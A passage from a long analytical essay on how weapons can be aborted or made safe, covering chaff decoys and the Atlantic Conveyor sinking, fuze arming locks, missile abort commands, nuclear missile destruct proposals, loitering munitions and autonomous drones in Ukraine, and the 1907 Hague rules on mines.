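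But 23 of the 27 were Styx missiles that Syrian boats fired at small Israeli vessels in 1973. In another case, reports disagree about whether chaff or gunfire stopped the missile. The Center for Maritime Strategy adds that Schulte's incidents included no modern missiles and few large ships. The decoys' perfect record in his data is therefore a poor guide to what a crew could expect now, and there is little public evidence of how well decoys work against current missiles.

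Decoys also run out, and a chaff cloud soon disperses, so they can't protect a ship for long. Some seekers can tell a ship from a chaff cloud, and some missiles home in on a jammer's signal. The drones DW describes receive their pilots' commands through an optical fibre, so there is no radio link to jam.

### Atlantic Conveyor

Even a decoy that works can send a missile towards somebody else. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine jets fired Exocets at the British carrier group off the Falklands. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, and both missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies, instead of a warship. The Royal Navy (2021) gives the death toll as twelve.

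The British government said that the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and had locked on to Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). Brooks (2022), who had been an officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack in more detail from ships' logs and witnesses in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* The ship had no chaff launchers because there had been no time to fit them.

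In Brooks's reconstruction, the missiles passed through Ambuscade's chaff and began searching again. Hermes lay ahead with her bow towards them and chaff trailing behind her, and Atlantic Conveyor lay side-on. Atlantic Conveyor was supposed to turn her stern towards the missiles to present a smaller echo, but Hermes ordered her to a heading of 040 degrees. Brooks suspects the message was garbled, because a turn of 40 degrees to port would have pointed her stern the right way. This is speculative, but it would explain the order without supposing that anyone meant to sacrifice the ship, an intention that Sandy Woodward, the admiral in command, denied.

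The chaff probably protected the warships, but both missiles flew on with live warheads. Firing the chaff still seems justified, because a hit on Hermes could have killed far more people and perhaps ended the British campaign. The mistake was to leave a ship within the missiles' reach without giving it decoys. Woodward wrote in his diary that using merchant ships as spare targets was probably a bad idea unless they had chaff too.

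### Making a fallback affordable

A defender can sometimes create a fallback that the weapon lacks. Iron Dome predicts where rockets will land, so a defender can let many of them fall, and decoys give a ship's crew a less drastic option than shooting. Shelters reduce the harm when a defender wrongly holds fire or an interceptor misses.

Israel had about 10 damage claims for each person killed or wounded by rockets in 2008–09, and about 41 in 2014. Better shelters and warnings are the most likely reason casualties fell relative to building damage.

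That protection also depends on the weapon. In June 2025 an Iranian ballistic missile hit two safe rooms in Petah Tikva and killed two people. A senior officer told Calcalist that only a shelter with reinforced concrete three metres thick could reliably withstand a direct hit.

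## Shells and missiles already in flight

Holding fire is possible only before the weapon is fired. After that, a shell or missile has speed, perhaps unburnt fuel, and usually an explosive, and no crew or computer can make these disappear. Unlike some drones, it can't wait in the air while somebody checks the target. An abort may move the harm elsewhere or reduce it, but the weapon or its debris will still fall.

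Early on 10 September 2025, during a Russian drone incursion into Poland, an object tore through the roof of a retired couple's house in the village of Wyryki-Wola without injuring them. Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025) relays a Polish newspaper's report that the object was an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from a Polish F-16 and that its guidance had failed. According to The War Zone's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16's AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025), safety devices in the fuze kept the warhead from exploding, and the impact alone did the damage. Both accounts depend on an unnamed security source, but the physics is plausible. A 100-kilogram missile moving at 300 metres a second has 4.5 million joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a kilogram of TNT.

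### Fuze safety before launch

A missile on its rack does have a safe state, and it can stay there for years. A safety and arming device keeps it there by preventing the fuze from setting off the warhead until the missile is well on its way. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes the methods that US Navy engineers at China Lake, California, had developed over some thirty years.

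The main explosive in a warhead is hard to set off, so a fuze usually starts with a detonator, a small amount of much more sensitive explosive. Its shock passes through a chain of less sensitive charges to the warhead. Engineers call this chain the explosive train. Heat, static electricity or a knock might set off the detonator by accident, so in an interrupted explosive train a solid barrier separates the detonator from the next charge. The barrier stops the shock if the detonator goes off in storage, and arming the fuze removes the barrier.

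At least two independent locks hold the barrier in place. Each must respond to a different physical condition, and at least one of those conditions must arise after launch begins. Launch acceleration works well as one of these conditions for missiles, because dropping a missile causes a sharp jolt but not a long, steady push. Bombs are harder to design for, since little happens to a falling bomb that could not also happen at some other time.

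The US standard allows no more than one safety failure in a million opportunities before arming is due to start. Nobody can run enough tests to confirm that rate directly. With two locks, each needs to fail no more than once in a thousand times, which is testable, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. This holds only if the locks fail independently. Fowler gives the example of an electronic fuze in which a single stray voltage could imitate the signals for both locks. If a shared cause like that arises once in 10,000 opportunities, then however reliable each lock is, the overall failure rate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit.

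More than 175,000 units of one family of Navy devices that relies on launch acceleration had entered service since 1957 without a safety failure. That record alone establishes, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one device in 58,000 has a safety failure. The rest of the case for a rate of one in a million has to come from analysis of the design.

The device also delays arming until the weapon is far enough away that an explosion wouldn't hurt the people who launched it. If that distance is 200 metres and the missile averages 400 metres a second, the delay is half a second. Designers sometimes accept a shorter distance so that the weapon works against a nearby enemy, who may shoot back.

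If the launch goes wrong, for example because the rocket motor burns too weakly, the locks stay closed and the weapon lands without exploding. Fowler counts this as a fuze that worked. The locks are a fail-safe in the full engineering sense, but they only prevent the explosive from detonating.

Arming is normally irreversible. The acceleration that opens the lock does not later reverse and close it, and a mechanism to put the barrier back would need its own power and signal. That mechanism could also fail and stop the weapon from working, when designers may have to show that the device works 99.5% of the time. Some electronic fuzes have no barrier and arm by charging a capacitor. These would be easier to disarm, because a circuit can drain the capacitor, but the circuit would still need a signal to do so.

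### Who can abort, and until when

After launch, the possibilities depend on how the weapon finds its target.

| Weapon | Who can abort it | Until when | Where the remains fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | Nobody, though some shells self-destruct | The moment of firing | Along the original path, whole or in fragments |
| Missile that needs the launcher's radar | The crew, by withdrawing the beam | A few seconds before impact | Ahead on its last course, perhaps with a live warhead |
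| Missile with a data link and an abort command | The crew, by radio | As long as a command can arrive and take effect | Ahead in pieces, or wherever the crew diverts it |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Usually nobody | Launch, or the end of any early radio link | Wherever its seeker or a fault takes it |

At 4,500 rounds a minute, a Phalanx gun fires 75 bullets a second. If they average 900 metres a second, about 125 are in flight towards a target 1.5 kilometres away. An order to hold fire prevents further shots but can't stop those 125. At sea, most of the misses fall in the water. The version of Phalanx that protects bases on land fires over places where people live, so it uses explosive shells that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. People below then face small falling fragments instead of live shells. The shells self-destruct without anyone having to decide, but they can still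 hit a friendly aircraft before they do.

Some missiles, including the SM-2 that Aegis ships fire at aircraft, home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. If the crew stops the beam, the missile has nothing to follow. The crew of USS Gettysburg may have done this to the second missile the ship fired in 2024, although an ordinary miss is more likely. A radar fault had a similar effect when a German warship fired at an American drone that year.

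Withdrawing the beam works much better early than late. A guided missile normally heads for where the target will be, so it may still hit an aircraft that holds a straight course. Without lift, gravity would pull an unguided missile 490 metres below its path in ten seconds, but only 20 metres in two seconds and 5 metres in one. A large warhead could still damage an aircraft at the shorter distances if the fuze works. Any other missile that depends on the same beam would also lose its guidance.

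Fire-and-forget missiles carry their own seekers, so the launching crew can turn away and survive, but usually nobody can call the missiles back. Some, including the AIM-120, receive updates from the launching aircraft early in the flight, but a link that carries target positions does not necessarily carry an abort command.

On 7 August 2018, a Spanish Eurofighter accidentally fired an AIM-120 missile over Estonia during a NATO exercise. CSIS's *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise* explains that the jet normally requires several pilot inputs before firing, but that its visual mode can skip some of the checks. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Estonia concludes its investigation of AMRAAM air-to-air missile incident last year* (2019) attributes the launch to the pilot's failure to follow safety rules. The missile carried up to 10 kilograms of explosive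 and had a self-destruct function for such accidents. DW reported at the time that it might have landed intact, and Forces News still described it as unrecovered after the investigation, so it is uncertain whether the self-destruct function worked.

Self-destruction can also conflict with fuze safety. Many missiles destroy themselves by detonating their own warheads, which they can do only if the fuze has armed. If the fuze detects a bad launch and does not arm, the missile comes down intact, as the one in Poland reportedly did. Self-destruction might have spared the house there, but it might also have scattered fragments over the village.

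### Ten seconds to abort

When a missile has an abort command, the crew's main problem is having enough time to use it. Suppose a missile is flying at 800 metres a second and is 8 kilometres from an aircraft when the first sign appears that the aircraft is friendly. If the aircraft is crossing the missile's path, its own motion hardly changes the distance, and the missile will reach it in 10 seconds. The times in the table are assumptions, and are fairly generous for an alert crew.

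| Step | Time taken | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the sign | 4 s | 4.8 km |
| The person in charge decides and gives the order | 3 s | 2.4 km |
| An operator sends the command | 2 s | 0.8 km |
| The missile receives it and acts | 0.5 s | 0.4 km |

The crew succeeds with half a second to spare. If the aircraft is flying towards the missile at 250 metres a second, the two meet after 7.6 seconds and the crew fails. If it is flying away at that speed, the crew has 14.5 seconds. During the Gettysburg shooting, almost five minutes passed without an order to stop. A missile that kept up 800 metres a second for that long would cover 240 kilometres, well beyond the SM-2's range.

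Even a successful abort leaves the aircraft in some danger. If the missile breaks up 400 metres away, its pieces are still moving at about 800 metres a second, and the first reach the aircraft in about half a second. Breaking up earlier gives the pieces more room to spread out and slow down.

It also matters where the pieces of a destroyed missile land. Without air resistance, pieces that start out moving horizontally at speed v from height h would travel v · √(2h/g) before landing, which is about 26 kilometres from 5,000 metres at 800 metres a second. Air resistance brings light pieces down far sooner, but a heavy section of motor could land well past the point where the crew pressed the destruct button. If the missile still has enough speed to reach the sea, steering it there keeps the pieces together, but it also keeps the warhead intact for longer.

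### The SM-3 test of June 2017

The SM-3 is a ship-launched interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles above the atmosphere by colliding with them. On 21 June 2017, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired a new version at a target missile launched from Kauai, Hawaii. The Missile Defense Agency's announcement, *Aegis Missile Defense Test Conducted* (2017), reported that the target was not intercepted but gave no cause.

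A month later, Defense News' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* cited an unnamed source who said the sailor in charge of the ship's encrypted data exchanges had accidentally marked the target as friendly. The War Zone's *Report Says Missile Defense Test Failed Because Sailor Pushed The Wrong Button* adds that this label triggered an order for the interceptor to end the engagement, and the interceptor blew itself up.

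CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) attributes the finding of sailor error to the Missile Defense Agency, but Defense News reports that the agency's head did not comment on the finding. While the review continued, he ruled out the interceptor and the Aegis system as root causes, which is at least consistent with sailor error.

If the account is right, the abort function worked as designed but acted on false information. The cause resembles the reported trouble with Patriot's launchers in 2003, when making them ready also released them to fire. Here, one button both recorded an opinion about the target and destroyed the interceptor. An SM-3 flies for minutes, so there would probably be time to ask for confirmation, but in the example above, asking would use up much of the ten seconds available.

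The mistake wasted one Navy interceptor and a test. In combat, the ballistic missile would have continued towards its target, and the ship might not have had time for another shot.

Whether an abort function saves lives overall depends on how often crews shoot at friendly forces and how often they abort good shots. Patriot's record in 2003 allows a rough estimate. Its crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly jets, and the two mistakes killed three people. If crews could have aborted half of the mistaken shots, the function would have saved (2/11) × 0.5 × 1.5, or about 0.14 lives per engagement. If crews wrongly abort a good shot with probability w, and each missile that gets through kills 28 people, as one Iraqi Scud did at a barracks in Dhahran in 1991, the expected loss is (9/11) × w × 28, or about 23w lives per engagement. The lives saved and lost are equal when w is about 0.6%,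 or one good shot in 170.

Tired crews in a hurry would find that standard hard to meet, but it is probably stricter than necessary, because most missiles that get through kill far fewer than 28 people. If each killed three people on average, the function would be worth having even if crews wrongly aborted one good shot in 20.

An abort command can also fail by arriving in the wrong order. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a hazard analysis of the US ballistic missile defence system, using a fictional system to illustrate the results. A fire-control computer enables a launch station to fire, then receives information that the target is friendly and sends a disable command over a different channel. If the first command is delayed, the station receives "disable" and then "enable", and ends up ready to fire at a friendly target. This can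 happen without any part breaking. An obvious repair would be to number the commands so that the station ignores an older one that arrives late.

### Bombers that turn back

Nuclear forces include some weapons that are easy to recall and others that nobody can. In the 1950s, the US Air Force adopted the term "fail safe" for the recallable ones. Its chief of staff explained the scheme in a top-secret 1958 document, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, identifies it as one of the first known uses of the term in nuclear operations.

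Under this scheme, crews took off on an alert and flew towards their targets, but turned back at a set point unless they received a "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the further checks crews had to make on a coded order before continuing.

Bombers that heard nothing therefore turned back, whereas on the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the cruiser was free to keep firing if it heard nothing from the admiral's staff. The Air Force's rule would have somewhat reduced its strength in a real war. At the tested rate, five bombers in every hundred would have turned back, and an enemy could have turned back more by jamming the radio.

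The chief of staff wrote in a memorandum that launching bombers on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk", which was too optimistic. Nuclear-armed bombers later crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Still, a bomber can turn back, land and stay on the ground. In the same memorandum, the chief of staff warned against launching missiles on an uncertain alert because they "could not be turned back".

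### Why nuclear missiles have no abort

American nuclear missiles still carry no destruct systems, although test missiles do. Controllers in California blew up an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific in November 2023, as Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III test provides vital data before termination* reports. They destroyed another in July 2011 after it exceeded its safety limits, according to *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure*.

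The Air Force left the destruct system off operational missiles because it feared that an enemy would use it. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, warning that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons. No enemy is trying to send the destruct signal on a test range. In a war, one stolen code or hidden flaw might disable many missiles together, just as one stray voltage can defeat two locks in a fuze.

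In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) made the most detailed public case for adding an abort mechanism to missiles. He pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its own weapons involved in an accident. A country can do little to keep that promise for a missile in flight if it has no way to destroy it.

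In Frankel's design, sensors detect the launch, and the leaders who could have authorised it decide whether to abort. If they choose to abort, a satellite relays a secret random number to the missile, which compares it with a stored copy. He calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it.

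Theft of the codes is a more serious worry than guessing. Frankel proposed splitting the codes between several sites and adding a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct system once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack. The second code protects a deliberate attack well, but leaders who then discovered that they had acted on a false alarm could no longer abort. Frankel would therefore not send it after a launch based only on warning of an attack. Those missiles could still be aborted but would remain exposed to a stolen code, a tradeoff that no arrangement of codes seems to avoid.

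Time is less of an obstacle for a long-range missile than for a ship. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, and one from a submarine takes about half that. Allen and Levin argue that a signal could get through for most of the flight, until hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio. They want the Pentagon to include a way to abort the flight in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, and think modern encryption answers the old fear of sabotage. But they assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which is a large part of what the sceptics doubt.

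The targeted country also has to believe that the missile has been aborted. Disarming the warhead silently would be the cheapest method, but Frankel rejected relying on it alone because the other side would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. A conventional explosion in space would be visible on radar, though a dishonest country could fake one. He therefore also considered a very small nuclear explosion near the top of the missile's arc, which satellites could confirm from its X-rays. Cruise missiles would be simpler to abort, since a command could turn them towards an empty stretch of ocean.

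Retired submarine commanders also objected, telling Frankel that they disliked the added complexity and the risk of unreliable weapons. Another objection is that leaders might launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds, although Frankel doubted that they would take that gamble. He thought the extra 20 minutes or so for checking a warning could even strengthen deterrence by making a quick launch more believable. However, the other side might launch its own missiles before the abort arrived.

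Aborting a nuclear missile in flight could prevent enormous destruction. A 300-kilogram warhead that hits the ground at 3 kilometres a second without exploding releases about as much energy as a third of a tonne of TNT. If it exploded with a yield of 300 kilotons, it would release nearly a million times as much. The abort would still leave wreckage and perhaps scattered plutonium, but if one missile were launched by accident, this would be far less harmful than a nuclear explosion. The argument against an abort system depends on how likely an enemy is to use it to disable a whole force, and on whether fear of that would itself make war more likely. Public evidence cannot settle either question.

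A US government review considered destruct devices for land-based, submarine-launched and cruise missiles, and later for bombs, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The review produced five options, including one called "active enable". The public summary does not define the term, but the name suggests a warhead that would work only if it received a further signal, much as a bomber needs a "go" order to attack. Such a warhead would fail safe if communications broke down, but an enemy could also disable it by jamming the signal.

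Little is public about what the committee recommended on destruct devices or whether anyone acted on it. The review also examined coded locks that prevent an unauthorised launch from submarines, which the Navy had installed by about 1997. A lock keeps a missile in the safe state it already has, which is much easier to engineer than a way to return it to a safe state after launch. A second review ended in 2024, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, but the government has not published its findings.

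## Loitering munitions and drones that can break off

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles while its operator or software looks for a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Unlike a shell or an ordinary missile, it can often delay the attack after launch, so it is closer than most weapons to an automated car that can stop. But it has to keep flying while it waits, so unlike a parked car, it can wait only as long as its fuel or battery lasts.

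In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having an operator who approves each strike and can call it off. Public sources reveal little about how much control operators have in combat, so the manufacturers' descriptions are often the best evidence available.

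### Ways to break off

The Switchblade 600 is an American munition that soldiers launch from a tube and control with a tablet. According to a press release from its maker, AeroVironment, an operator who sees civilians near the target can "wave off" the attack at any time, then attack the same target or another one (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). The Harop, a larger Israeli munition, can search for nine hours. Its manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), says that a remote operator supervises it and can abort. For the smaller Mini Harpy, Janes quotes a company statement that promises control "up to the last moment".

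These are sales claims, but the basic claim that the weapon can break off a dive is believable, since that takes only a working radio link and enough height to pull up. Control up to the last moment can't be literally true, because pulling up takes time.

The older Harpy homes in on radar transmissions, and IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025) calls the current version "fully autonomous". According to Weapons Parade, a hobbyist website, the Harpy goes back to circling if the radar stops transmitting, and destroys itself if it runs out of fuel without finding a target. The site is a weak source, but both behaviours make sense for a weapon that follows a signal. The attacker loses little when the Harpy goes back to circling, because a radar that has switched off can't guide missiles at aircraft. This doesn't protect the crew of a friendly or civilian radar that keeps transmitting. Bode and Watts note that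 it is unclear whether any armed force has used Harpy in its autonomous mode.

Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, cannot circle, but the aircrew can limit where it searches. Before launch, they enter the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching, and destroys itself if it has found nothing (Mulholland, 2006, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*). These limits protect people outside the search area, but not someone inside it whose vehicle looks like a tank on radar. According to Army Technology, the RAF asked in 2008 for an urgent upgrade that would put a person in control and reduce the risk to bystanders. This suggests that it did not consider the search limits sufficient for the wars it was then fighting.

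The size of the search area matters a great deal. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes an American munition called LOCAAS in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). It could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles, about 160 square kilometres, for mobile missile launchers. Suppose that each square kilometre contains one civilian vehicle, and that the software has a 1 in 200 chance of mistaking each for a launcher. If there is no real launcher in the area, the chance of at least one mistake is

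1 − 0.995¹⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

In an area of 10 square kilometres, it would be about 5%. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. Work says a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

An operator can also fly an unused munition to a disposal area, such as an empty field or the sea, and crash it there. Landing it for reuse is better. Rafael, another Israeli manufacturer, advertises this for its Spike Firefly, a small munition with rotors that can fly back to the soldiers who launched it. The soldiers then have to pick it up, so its fuze must still be unarmed or they must have a reliable way to make it safe.

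### One flight from launch to impact

AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* lists an endurance of at least 40 minutes, a cruising speed of 104 kilometres an hour and a dash speed of 160. A munition with this performance that soldiers could also land and reuse would take about 14 minutes at cruising speed to reach a search area 25 kilometres away.

The latest time at which it can leave for a landing place or disposal area is

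t = T − D / v

where T is its total endurance, D the distance to that place and v its cruising speed. To get back to the launch site, it has to leave the search area by about minute 26. To reach a disposal area 5 kilometres away, it has until minute 37. The operator therefore has about 11 minutes of searching during which giving up costs only time. If the search area were more than about 35 kilometres away, the munition could not get home at all.

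The table applies the three safe-state tests at each stage, assuming that the radio link works.

| Point in the flight | Fallback | Can the munition reach it in time? | Can it remain there? | Is the cost low if the target is real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, minutes 14 to 26 | Circle, or fly back and land | Yes | Yes, once it has landed | Usually, since another attack is possible |
| Searching, minutes 26 to 37 | Circle, or crash in the disposal area | Yes | Yes, as wreckage | It costs one munition |
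| Searching, minutes 37 to 40 | Crash or self-destruct nearby | Yes | Yes, as wreckage | It costs one munition and may endanger people below |
| At the edge of the permitted area | Turn back and circle | Yes, if it knows its position | Until the battery runs low | Usually, though a moving target may escape |
| Early in the final dive | Pull up and circle | Yes | Until the battery runs low | Usually, though the enemy may take cover |
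| Last few seconds of the dive | None | No | – | – |

A munition needs accurate navigation to stay inside its area. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation and the munition's computer does not allow for a wind of 5 metres a second, the munition drifts 3 kilometres in ten minutes. It could then attack outside the area while its computer still calculated that it was inside. Comparing the ground with stored images can correct this drift. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a defence adviser's warning that Russian long-range drones now do this. The technique makes the drones harder to jam, but it could also keep a munition inside its area.

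Popular Science's *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile* says that a Harop stops being a drone and becomes a missile at "the point of no return". That point depends on the angle of the dive. The height that a munition needs in order to break off is roughly

h = v · t · sin θ + (v² / a) · (1 − cos θ)

where v is its speed, t the time the operator takes to react, θ the dive angle and a the acceleration with which it can pull up. The first term is the height lost while the operator reacts, and the second is the height lost while pulling up. The table assumes a dive from 200 metres at 160 kilometres an hour, a reaction time of three seconds including the delay in the video, and an acceleration of twice gravity.

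| Dive angle | Length of dive | Latest moment to notice a problem | Time available to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 26 s | 3 s before impact | 23 s |
| 45° | 6.4 s | 4 s before impact | 2.4 s |
| 90° | 4.5 s | Before the dive begins | None |

According to IAI's brochure, Harop can attack at a shallow or steep angle. A shallow approach gives the operator far more time to see a child run into the road, but also gives the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

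A shallow approach can also break the radio link without jamming, because the munition drops below the operator's horizon. By the formula used earlier for ships' radars, an operator with an antenna 2 metres high loses sight of a munition 40 kilometres away when it falls below about 69 metres. On the 10-degree approach, that happens nine seconds before impact, so the operator can no longer break off the attack well before the munition becomes unable to pull up. A relay closer to the target would help maintain the link.

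### When the radio link fails

Most reusable surveillance drones fly home along a stored route if they lose their control link. The operators lose some video but keep the aircraft. Even this can fail, as it did in September 2009, when the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a fighter to shoot it down before it left the country.

A one-way munition usually has nowhere to return to, so someone has to decide before launch what it will do if the control link fails. An enemy can then trigger that behaviour by jamming the link.

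| Preset action | If the target is real | If the target is wrong or civilians have appeared | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | The attack may succeed | Nobody can stop it | Little |
| Circle until the link returns | The attack is late or never happens | No harm until the battery runs out | Protection while the jammer works |
| Fly to a landing place or disposal area | The attack fails | Little harm | Protection, and perhaps a clue to the launch site |
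| Crash or self-destruct at once | The attack fails | Possible harm to people below | Protection, and some choice of where the munition falls |

A drone that continues its attack when jammed defeats the jammer, but its operator can no longer call it off. Jamming could therefore harm the people it is meant to protect. If soldiers jam drones near a hospital, an operator who has just recognised the hospital cannot stop the attack.

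How dangerous it is to continue depends on how long ago somebody last looked. Suppose that civilians enter the danger area once every ten minutes on average. The chance that some have arrived within t minutes of the last clear picture is

1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance is 1% after six seconds, about 10% after a minute and 63% after ten minutes. A jammer beside the target is usually most effective at close range, where its signal overpowers the more distant operator's. If it breaks the link for the last kilometre, a munition at dash speed flies without contact for about 23 seconds, and the chance is about 4%.

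A sensible compromise might therefore be to let the munition continue only if the operator has confirmed the target and the link to the operator fails within, say, 30 seconds of impact. Otherwise, it would circle for a while and then go to a disposal area. An enemy with a longer-range jammer could still stop it, so the compromise would give up some military effect to reduce wrong strikes.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

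Both sides in Ukraine now use drones that continue after losing the link. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand most of the way, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment says in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that some drones can complete their mission after jamming cuts them off. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) relays an account from soldiers who use the Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drone's software helps pick out a target, locks on and flies to impact, with or without a pilot.

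Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) describes Russian drones that also keep homing on a target after losing their link. This behaviour is probably real, since soldiers who use such drones and researchers in a country attacked with them give much the same description, but none of these accounts shows how reliable it is.

AeroVironment claims that newer Switchblades can recognise people, vehicles and ships even when communications are poor (ASDNews, *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition*, 2025). The company also advertises the wave-off feature, but this needs a link to the operator, so it may not be available when communications are poor.

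In these cases, a person normally picks the target before the software takes over. A Russian Molniya drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was an exception. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people.

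The evidence is better than for most claims about autonomous weapons. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer and no antenna in the wreckage, and Ukrainian officials say they could read the drone's list of target types because the code was unencrypted. Nvidia confirmed the identity of computers that reporters had photographed in two similar drones. The officials belong to one side of the war, but if they are right about the antenna, nobody could have called off the attack by radio, even without jamming.

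A Ukrainian manufacturer has described an earlier test with the same limitation. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years before the report and killed two Russian soldiers. In SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, the manufacturer, who calls it a one-off test, says the drones flew for roughly ten minutes before switching to autonomous operation, with "no connection to the drone at all". There was no footage of the strikes, and soldiers inferred the results by sending other drones to look afterwards.

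There seems to be no well-documented case of a drone in Ukraine breaking off an attack because its software could not reliably identify the target. The technique is fairly simple. Recognition software usually gives each object a confidence score, and a designer could make the drone pull up whenever the score falls below a set level. Kramer reports that some of the Russian test drones came down without exploding, but a faulty fuze is a likelier explanation than a deliberate abort.

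Designers of cheap drones may also see little reason to add a way to break off an attack. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even a 25% error rate would not matter militarily if an army launched enough drones. If errors were independent, four drones would have a 99.6% chance of including at least one that worked properly. But the four would also make one error on average, and sending more drones makes things worse if that error is an attack on a bus.

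### What waiting costs

An abort can waste a scarce weapon and warn the enemy. A munition that pulls up over a command post may cause everyone inside to leave, and the longer it circles, the longer its operator may have to transmit. Transmitting can be deadly, since drone operators have become prime targets in Ukraine.

Work makes a broader objection to requiring an off switch on every weapon. His example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 people, and he thinks the requirement could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. He is probably right about that bomb, but his argument is much weaker for a munition that circles for 20 minutes and already sends video to an operator.

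The usual reply to the military objection is that an attacker, unlike a ship's crew facing a missile, can normally try again. The tank that escapes today may still be there tomorrow. Let p be the chance that the target is what the operator thinks it is, V the value of destroying it, W the harm done by hitting the wrong thing, and c the chance of losing the opportunity by waiting. If a second look settles the question, waiting is better whenever

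c < (1 − p) · W / (p · V)

With p at 90% and W equal to V, the operator should wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 11%. If a wrong strike is five times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold rises to 56%. The case for waiting is stronger if the munition can land and be reused, because after a failed search it only needs its battery recharged.

A loitering munition that can break off its attack still lacks a safe state when its target is killing people in the meantime. Suppose that a mortar is hitting a platoon and killing one soldier every two minutes on average. The munition's operator is 90% sure of having found the mortar, and a mistaken strike would kill three people. Attacking at once would kill an average of 0.1 × 3, or 0.3, people by mistake. Each minute of waiting would allow an average of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, deaths that a strike would have prevented.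 The expected deaths from waiting equal those from attacking after 40 seconds, which is roughly the time the munition needs to fly one circle with a radius of 200 metres. If the operator is only 70% sure, the break-even time is about two and a half minutes.

The operator therefore has time for another look, but probably can't bring the munition back and try again tomorrow. If the operator loses the link, circling leaves the platoon under fire, while continuing without supervision is especially dangerous because friendly soldiers may be only a few hundred metres from the mortar. A second munition overhead would help if the first has to break off, but jamming could cut the links to both at once.

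## Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

A loitering munition can wait only until its battery runs down. In some mines, a dead battery is the fallback, because the mine can't fire without power. Treaties have required certain mines and torpedoes to become harmless since 1907, about half a century before the US Air Force adopted the term "fail safe" for its bombers.

### The rules of 1907

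A contact mine is a floating case of explosive that goes off when a ship hits it. Dunley, in *Mines*, regards contact mines as the first autonomous weapons, since no person decides which ship sets one off. Navies first used them on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and many broke loose and drifted down the coast of China. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, although China had been neutral. Britain wanted to ban contact mines, but Germany and the United States were opposed.

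The conference settled on Hague Convention VIII, which restricts mines and torpedoes instead of banning them. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

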